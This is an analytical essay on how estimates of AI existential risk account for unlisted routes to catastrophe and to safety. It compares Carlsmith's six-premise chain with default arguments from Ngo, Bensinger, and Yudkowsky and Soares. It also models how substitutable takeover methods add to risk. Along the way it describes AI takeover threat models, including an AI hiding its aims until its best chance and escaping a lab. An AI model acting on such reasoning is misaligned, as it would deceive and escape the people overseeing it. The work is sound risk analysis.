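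Doubting the story told by Carlsmith's six premises leaves open what happens instead. Suppose the doubt leads an author to cut the probability of the six premises from 5.1% to 3.4%. The other 1.7 points must be divided between survival and the residual, which is the probability of catastrophe by routes outside the chain. If the author thinks these futures are about as dangerous as Carlsmith thinks other futures outside his chain are, nearly all of the points go to survival and the total risk falls. If the author instead expects the same AI systems to cause a catastrophe in some way the chain doesn't describe, most of the points go to the residual and the total hardly changes.

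Carlsmith's report gives reasons to expect unlisted routes to both catastrophe and safety. He says a takeover would probably involve methods that people are badly placed to anticipate, but he also expects people to respond to AI failures with product recalls, laws, treaties and perhaps bans that would seem out of the question today. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more use and wider spread of nuclear weapons than the world has seen. A forecaster who made that mistake would have missed routes to safety.

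Soares's picture of survival, in which a careful organisation aligns an AGI and uses it to protect the world, is also very specific. If such specific visions are generally wrong, humanity may survive in a way his list doesn't describe.

### A rule for symmetry

An author who makes an allowance for unnamed routes to catastrophe should also state the matching allowance for unnamed routes to safety, and vice versa, and give evidence for their relative size. The table lists the most useful pairs.

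| Allowance for catastrophe | Matching allowance for survival | Evidence on relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe happens though a step in the chain is false | Humanity survives though every listed survival story fails | How many new routes of each kind an equally long search finds |
| AI gains power by a method nobody has imagined | People stop it by a method nobody has imagined | How attackers and defenders have fared with earlier technologies |
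| The argument is wrong and the risk is higher | The argument is wrong and the risk is lower | Which way known errors in similar arguments went |

The two allowances can differ, and either can be zero, as long as the author gives a reason for each value. The pessimist might assume that unlisted routes lead to survival in 20% of the futures in which all four stories fail, and that unlisted catastrophes, such as a nuclear war over AI, occur in 3% of the futures in which one of them succeeds. The risk is then 0.656 × 0.8 + 0.344 × 0.03, or 53.5%.

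In a chain of steps that leads to catastrophe, an allowance for unnamed routes to safety usually belongs inside a step. Suppose an author adds two percentage points to Carlsmith's 5.1% for missing routes to catastrophe, then decides that his 40% for disempowerment leaves out ways that people might regain control. If correcting the 40% reduces the 5.1% by a quarter, the total falls from 7.1% to 5.8% (3.8% plus 2 points). If the 40% already includes those ways, it needs no correction.

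The best argument for giving more probability to unlisted catastrophes than to unlisted routes to safety is that a permanent catastrophe needs to happen only once, so even a small yearly risk accumulates. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues rely on this accumulation when they argue that oversight will eventually fail. It also applies to surviving by luck, because humanity would have to stay lucky. A misaligned AI might also search for routes to catastrophe that its opponents had missed.

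The best argument for giving more probability to unlisted survival routes is that people notice danger and respond to it. One effective response may be enough to prevent a catastrophe, including one that people improvise at the time. The people who make these estimates have also probably searched harder for ways to fail than for ways to survive, so their lists may be missing more survival routes. Carlsmith, for example, says that he and the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. Humanity's record of surviving past dangers offers some support, but it is a biased sample, since nobody would be around to record an extinction.

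The deadline affects how much weight the first case deserves. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to only about 4% between 2026 and 2070, so the argument from accumulation deserves little weight in an estimate like Carlsmith's. The second case depends on how fast AI improves, because recalls, laws and treaties take time. An author should therefore allow more for unlisted survival routes if progress is slow than if it is fast.

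## Whether arguing from a default counts unknown routes better

A default-presumption argument starts from a general reason to expect catastrophe and doesn't list routes, so it can't omit one. This could account better for routes nobody has thought of, or it could just make the accounting impossible to check.

### Four arguments from a default

*AGI safety from first principles*, which the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published in 2020, divides the second-species argument into four premises:

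1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only a "significant chance" of all this, and only "without a concerted effort to prevent it". At the end of *AGI safety from first principles*, he ranks the premises by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. He worries that his arguments about goals treat AIs too much like people.

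Carlsmith gives a looser version of the argument before his six premises. He says intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling the world, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". People often support this by pointing out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Humans can also steer much of how they build AI, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He concludes that people should be extremely careful, but he gets his probability from the six premises instead.

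Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a stricter version in 2023, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the case for AI ruin as an explicit argument. It concerns AI that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as people can. Bensinger calls three of his premises strong defaults, which hold unless there is a breakthrough:

- Such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
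- They won't value human survival for its own sake.
- Developers will soon make them capable enough to kill everyone.

He adds that a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is very unlikely to come first. Using a linking premise, he then concludes that early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone. By "early" he usually means built within five years of the technology's invention. He says that people's real reasons for expecting ruin come from accumulated evidence, and that he wrote the argument out mainly to organise discussion.

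Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with the chess program Stockfish in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an answer on the website of their 2025 book. A human can't predict Stockfish's moves, because that would take someone at least as good at chess, but can easily predict that it will win. They argue that a more intelligent AI is likewise harder to predict step by step, but that it's easier to predict that it will get whatever it is aiming for.

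These conclusions differ a lot in strength. Ngo and Carlsmith offer reasons to take the danger seriously, while Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe unless something unusual prevents it.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Someone who bets on Stockfish to beat a human is betting only that it will win, so she collects her money even if it uses an opening she has never heard of. If superhuman AI would outmatch humanity in the same way, an estimate of the probability of a takeover already includes methods nobody has described.

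A list of methods also misleads when the danger comes from something that searches for ways around obstacles. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. Sealing three of the four cracks in a reactor removes much of the danger, but an AI blocked from three ways of getting money can put all its effort into a fourth.

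MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, also by Bensinger, tries to show that the danger doesn't depend on any particular plan. Bensinger argues that most possible plans that would achieve something extremely hard, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer, would kill everyone if carried out. He reasons that a plan is more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats, and that humans both use resources and pose a threat. His argument also needs the premise that AI developers will produce plans more like a random draw from this set than like the plans humans would write. He argues for that premise separately, and a critic can deny it without saying anything about methods of takeover.

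Descriptions of methods still matter to this argument. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer. Their examples are evidence that intelligence would be enough to win. Refuting one example weakens the argument only a little, because the AI could use another method. But if every example looked weak, a reader should become less sure that the AI would win.

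### Where the chess comparison is weak

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal uses the Elo system, which turns differences in chess ratings into odds, to calculate a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating the top player Magnus Carlsen and roughly a one in a million chance of beating the chess engine Stockfish 14. Those odds are for games in which both sides start with equal pieces. With only its king, Stockfish couldn't beat a beginner, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Somewhere between a full set of pieces and a lone king, the human becomes the favourite. An AI attempting a takeover might likewise begin with very few resources, while people would have the armies, the power stations and AI systems of their own.

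One reply is that Stockfish has to play the position it's given, whereas an AI that expected to lose could behave well and wait. A misaligned system could also gain much of its power peacefully, Carlsmith notes, by providing valuable goods and services. This is a good reply if the AI can hide its aims for long enough, but the chess comparison doesn't show that it can.

titotal also remarks that the real odds against Carlsen would depend less on the ratings than on whether he was drunk. If there were one chance in a thousand that he was too drunk to play properly, it would matter far more than the 1 in 24,000. The confident prediction about the winner leaves out the weaker player's most likely way of winning, which is an unlisted survival route in miniature.

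In the discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a commenter doubts that intelligence counts for as much outside games. A meteorologist knows far more about weather than you do, but would struggle to beat your guess about the weather on a single day a year from now. When uncertainty is great, an advantage in intelligence may help only on average over a long time, and a struggle for control of the world might be a single contest. The commenter was replying to the view that real life is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage would probably be decisive. The weather example shows that intelligence hardly helps with some tasks, but taking power may not be one of them, since an AI could avoid plans that depend on the weather.

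The chess comparison holds up against some other objections. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish misjudges as wins, yet Stockfish still easily beats every human. So showing that an AI does some tasks badly isn't enough to show that it would lose. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the writer would bet his life savings on the chess program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, but he concludes that superintelligence isn't omnipotence. Both points seem right. The comparison is good evidence that a sufficiently superior player wins by moves nobody foresaw, but poor evidence about how superior an AI would have to be.

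### A model of substitutable routes

Suppose there are 20 possible methods of takeover and each has a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them work or none do, the chance is 10%. Someone who says "there are so many ways it could happen" is imagining something like the first calculation.

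The second is closer to the truth if one capability determines whether all the routes work. Hacking a bank, designing a virus and talking a general into a coup look like separate methods, but whether an AI can do all three or none might depend on whether it is far better than people at planning.

A slightly richer model covers the cases in between. Let *q* be the chance that the AI has the deciding capability, and *r* the chance that each method works if it does. Without the capability, nothing works. The chance that at least one of *n* methods works is then

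*q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ].

In every row of the table, *q* × *r* is 10%, so each method on its own looks equally dangerous.

| Chance of the capability (*q*) | Chance each method works, given the capability (*r*) | 5 methods | 10 methods | 20 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 33.6% | 44.6% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

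An author who has thought of only five of the 20 methods misses about 47 percentage points in the top row. In the 20% row she misses less than one, because an AI with the capability nearly always succeeds with one of those five.

Default arguments are therefore right that nobody needs a complete list of methods when one capability decides the outcome. But in that case a short list would work nearly as well, and the number of unknown methods is no longer a reason for alarm. The risk can't rise above *q*, however many methods there are, so anyone arguing for a very high risk has to show that *q* is very high.

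In the table's top row, blocking 10 of the 20 methods cuts the risk from 88% to 65%, but in the third row the risk stays at 20%. If one capability determines whether any of the methods works, safeguards against particular methods are mostly wasted, and people should work on preventing the AI from getting that capability or wanting to use it.

The model's assumption that the AI can try every method favors the AI, because a failed attempt would alert people. In the second row, the risk with 20 methods falls from 49% to 24% if people shut the AI down after three failures, and to 10% if they do so after one. But an AI that knew this would wait for its best chance, which might be much better than *r*, so the 24% and 10% figures could be too low.

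### What the presumption makes hard to see

For someone judging an estimate, the biggest problem with a default argument is that it leaves no record of which routes were considered. Suppose someone puts the risk at 90% by default and then reads about AI systems with secret loyalties to a company's boss. If she stays at 90%, readers can't tell whether she had already counted that route or thinks it's irrelevant. They could tell if she had used a chain with a dated log of its "other routes" term. If the 90% covers only takeovers by misaligned AI, she should add something for a coup by humans, but nothing in the argument prompts her to.

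Arguing from a default can also hide how many things have to be true, as Carlsmith warns. Bensinger's argument is a good test because he has partly unpacked it, dividing his three strong defaults into ten narrower claims. Not all ten are separate requirements, so multiplying their probabilities would exaggerate the problem. But his argument does require all three defaults and the absence of a breakthrough. "Strong default" could reasonably describe a chance of 95%, 90% or 80%. If each of the four conditions has a 95% chance, given the ones before it, the product is 81%. At 90% it is 66%, and at 80% it is 41%.

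Bensinger anticipates this objection and says he could answer it by switching to probabilities, or by stipulating that a "strong default" is one strong enough for the conclusion to follow. The stipulation makes the argument valid, but it gives a critic who had accepted the defaults in their ordinary sense a reason to reject them. Bensinger also says he does not need to assume that there will be no breakthrough, because a breakthrough might not be good enough. His argument therefore has its own residual, which consists of catastrophes that happen despite a breakthrough.

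*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the book's conclusion needs a particular answer to all three questions, even an 80% probability for each answer gives only 51% for the conclusion. That would still be frightening, but it is far from the certainty in the book's title.

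#### Whose ignorance counts?

In arguments from a default, ignorance often raises the estimated probability of catastrophe. MIRI quotes Yudkowsky's remark that you don't get a 50-50 chance of winning the lottery just "because either you win or you don't". He thinks good futures are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the less people know about where they are steering, the less likely they are to reach one. If every argument about the future is unreliable, he says, you should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and almost no such arrangements include humans.

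Aryeh Englander, who was questioning Yudkowsky, drew a distinction that seems decisive between uncertainty about details within Yudkowsky's picture and uncertainty about whether the picture is right. Uncertainty about details, such as which method an AI would use, doesn't make survival more likely. But Englander pointed out that many of the alternative pictures imply a much lower risk, so giving them any weight should lower the estimate.

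Suppose the risk is 95% if Yudkowsky's picture is right and 10% if it's wrong. Someone who gives the picture a 70% chance of being right should put the total risk at 69.5%. To put it above 90%, she would need to be more than 94% sure the picture is right.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of people trying to build the first flying machine. Recruiting more optimists with different theories won't make the machine fly if you can see basic obstacles to stable flight. He's right that the number of optimists proves little, since any hard problem will attract some who haven't understood it. But he assumes that the obstacles he sees are real, and Englander was asking how he could be so sure. An outsider who can't tell which side has understood the problem has to give both some weight.

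Some evidence supports treating surprises as mostly bad. MIRI points out that complex software usually fails in ways its makers didn't expect, and that pleasant surprises are much rarer, which supports pessimism about alignment. But the same experience is also a reason to doubt that an AI's first takeover attempt would go smoothly, because that too would be a complex new project in a messy world. If a presumption applies this lesson only to humans, it includes unknown routes to ruin but leaves out unknown routes to safety, which breaks the symmetry rule unless there's a reason for the difference. An AI's greater ability could be such a reason, but then the presumption depends on how much greater that ability is.

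#### The choice of ground

Someone could use the same form of argument to presume survival. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, says people usually allow new technology and fix problems as they appear. He says that for each hard case, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. A critic could start from that record and ask for specific reasons why AI should be different.

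Nielsen, a scientist who is worried about superintelligence, does give reasons. He argues that capabilities may improve too fast for institutions to adapt, and that a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against. Once the discussion turns to specific claims about AI like these, it no longer matters much which side had the presumption at the start.

Bensinger, who claims that ruin is disjunctive, also concedes that success can require many conditions without failure being likely. NASA's rocket launches usually succeed, even though many things have to go right at once. The chance of failure also depends on how good people are at meeting the conditions. New launch systems, for example, have failed much more often on their first few flights than later.

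### Can anyone say what the default is?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probabilities of AI extinction as a basis for policy, whatever form of argument produced them. They say there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. A forecaster can use the record of similar events, as car insurers do. She can use a reliable theory, which is part of how scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement.

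Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI rest on judgement, because there are no similar events or reliable theory to base them on. These judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

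This criticism applies to both default arguments and chains. Analogies to chess and chimpanzees are very loose substitutes for a record of similar events, and Bensinger's strong defaults are a theory without measured quantities. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two is as much a judgement as a 90% presumption, but a reader can see the allowance and reject it without rejecting the rest of the argument.

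A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, the two of them can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say they look mainly for reasons the estimates might be too high because people who want governments to restrict freedom have to justify the numbers they rely on. That is a reasonable rule for making laws, but it's also a default. It's about who has to argue first rather than how likely a catastrophe is, so someone could accept it and still believe the risk was 50%.

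Another reader raised a more serious problem for default arguments, which is that the meaning of "by default" is less clear for AI than for other risks. Scientists can calculate what an asteroid will do if nobody intervenes, and for climate change they can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But companies try to make AI systems controllable as a normal part of making a product that people will buy, so it's hard to imagine a future in which AI becomes much more capable while nobody tries to make it do what people want.

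The commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless, because a probability of what will actually happen, including whatever people do about it, needs no such baseline. But the comment does expose an ambiguity, since Ngo's default assumes no concerted effort at prevention and Bensinger's assumes no breakthrough. A reader who takes either as a forecast has to ask how likely that condition is.

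### The test by kind of omission

The table compares Carlsmith's chain with the arguments from Ngo and Bensinger on six routes that an estimate might leave out. A "yes" means that the premises, as stated, allow for the route.

| Route | Kind of omission | Carlsmith's chain | Ngo | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI takes over by a method nobody imagined | Means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman AI escapes before anyone wants to deploy it | Variant | No | Yes | Yes |
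| Many AIs, none more intelligent than people, take over together | Variant | No | No | Yes, if they match people at science |
| Alignment becomes easy, but one careless developer's AI takes over | Variant | No | Yes | No, if a breakthrough made it easy |
| A government uses obedient AI to make its rule permanent | Source | No | No | No |
| People gradually lose power to obedient AI | Source | No | No | No |

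Arguing from a default has no special advantage in counting unlisted routes. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise already covers every route, and a default argument does so only if the reason for the default is sound. Default arguments may still help a reader choose a better probability for disempowerment, because the chess comparison leads her to consider the difference in ability as well as the takeover stories she knows.

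Arguments from a default have fewer conditions than Carlsmith's, so they cover some variants that his misses. Ngo's argument has no premise about whether a system is attractive to deploy, so an escape from a laboratory counts. Deleting or broadening that step in a chain of conditions would give the chain the same coverage. Bensinger's argument is also broad, but its conclusion wouldn't cover a takeover by an AI built 20 years after the technology's invention, because that AI would fall outside his usual meaning of "early".

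Neither covers unlisted sources, and *AGI safety from first principles* says so. Ngo sets aside misuse. He also sets aside structural changes such as the concentration of economic power, which he was reluctant to give much credence until people had studied them more.

Arguing for the default on a different ground can bring in a source of catastrophe that was left out. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether humans or the AI itself uses it. His example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus. He notes that some members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were trying to bring about the apocalypse, and that by one historian's account the cult had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Companies can train their systems to refuse such requests, but he expects other groups to build or modify systems that comply.

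Nielsen's argument covers both misuse and rogue AI, but unlike the others, it assumes there is a cheap, easy-to-use technology that could kill nearly everyone. He says nobody yet knows of one. His argument also barely covers a dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive. A broader argument therefore leaves out different routes and adds another uncertain premise.

Once a reader has accepted that a superior AI would find a way, an argument about misaligned AI still depends on three premises. People have to build such systems, the systems' aims have to conflict with human survival or control, and the systems have to be capable enough to win. If a reader gives these premises 80%, 60% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones, they multiply to 34%. To reach 90%, she would need to average about 96.5% on each. In the first case, the remaining 66% of futures also have some risk, from variants in which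 one of the premises is false and from every other source. A default argument therefore also needs an "other routes" term, though the part of that term that covers variants may be smaller.

### Questions to ask of a default argument

The following questions work for any argument of this kind. The answers here are for Ngo's.

1. **What event does it predict, and by when?** AIs gain control of humanity's future. There is no deadline, so nobody can compare it directly with an estimate for 2070.
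2. **What is the ground, and does it hold in cases where the answer is known?** The ground is that greater intelligence brings control. It holds for humans and chimpanzees but not for chimpanzees and mice, so it needs something added about how large the difference is, or what kind of intelligence matters.
3. **Which premises are left, and what do they multiply to?** There are four. A reader who keeps to Ngo's order of confidence might give 95% to people building such AIs, 65% to the AIs being agents with large-scale goals, 75% to those goals conflicting with ours and 85% to the AIs gaining control. The product is 39%.
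4. **What does "default" assume that people won't do?** It assumes that they make no concerted effort at prevention. If such an effort has a 70% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, the 39% falls to 19%.
5. **Which omissions does it cover?** It covers unlisted means and some variants. Misuse and structural harms need separate estimates.
6. **Does it leave room for unknown routes to safety?** Partly. Ngo says that whether AIs gain control depends on the speed of progress, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well people cooperate. The reader has to decide whether her 85% allows for ways of keeping control that aren't among these.
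7. **What evidence would lower the estimate?** Evidence that advanced AIs don't develop large-scale goals would lower it most directly, since Ngo is least sure of that premise. Blocking one method of takeover should hardly change it, unless the same safeguard would also stop the methods nobody has thought of.
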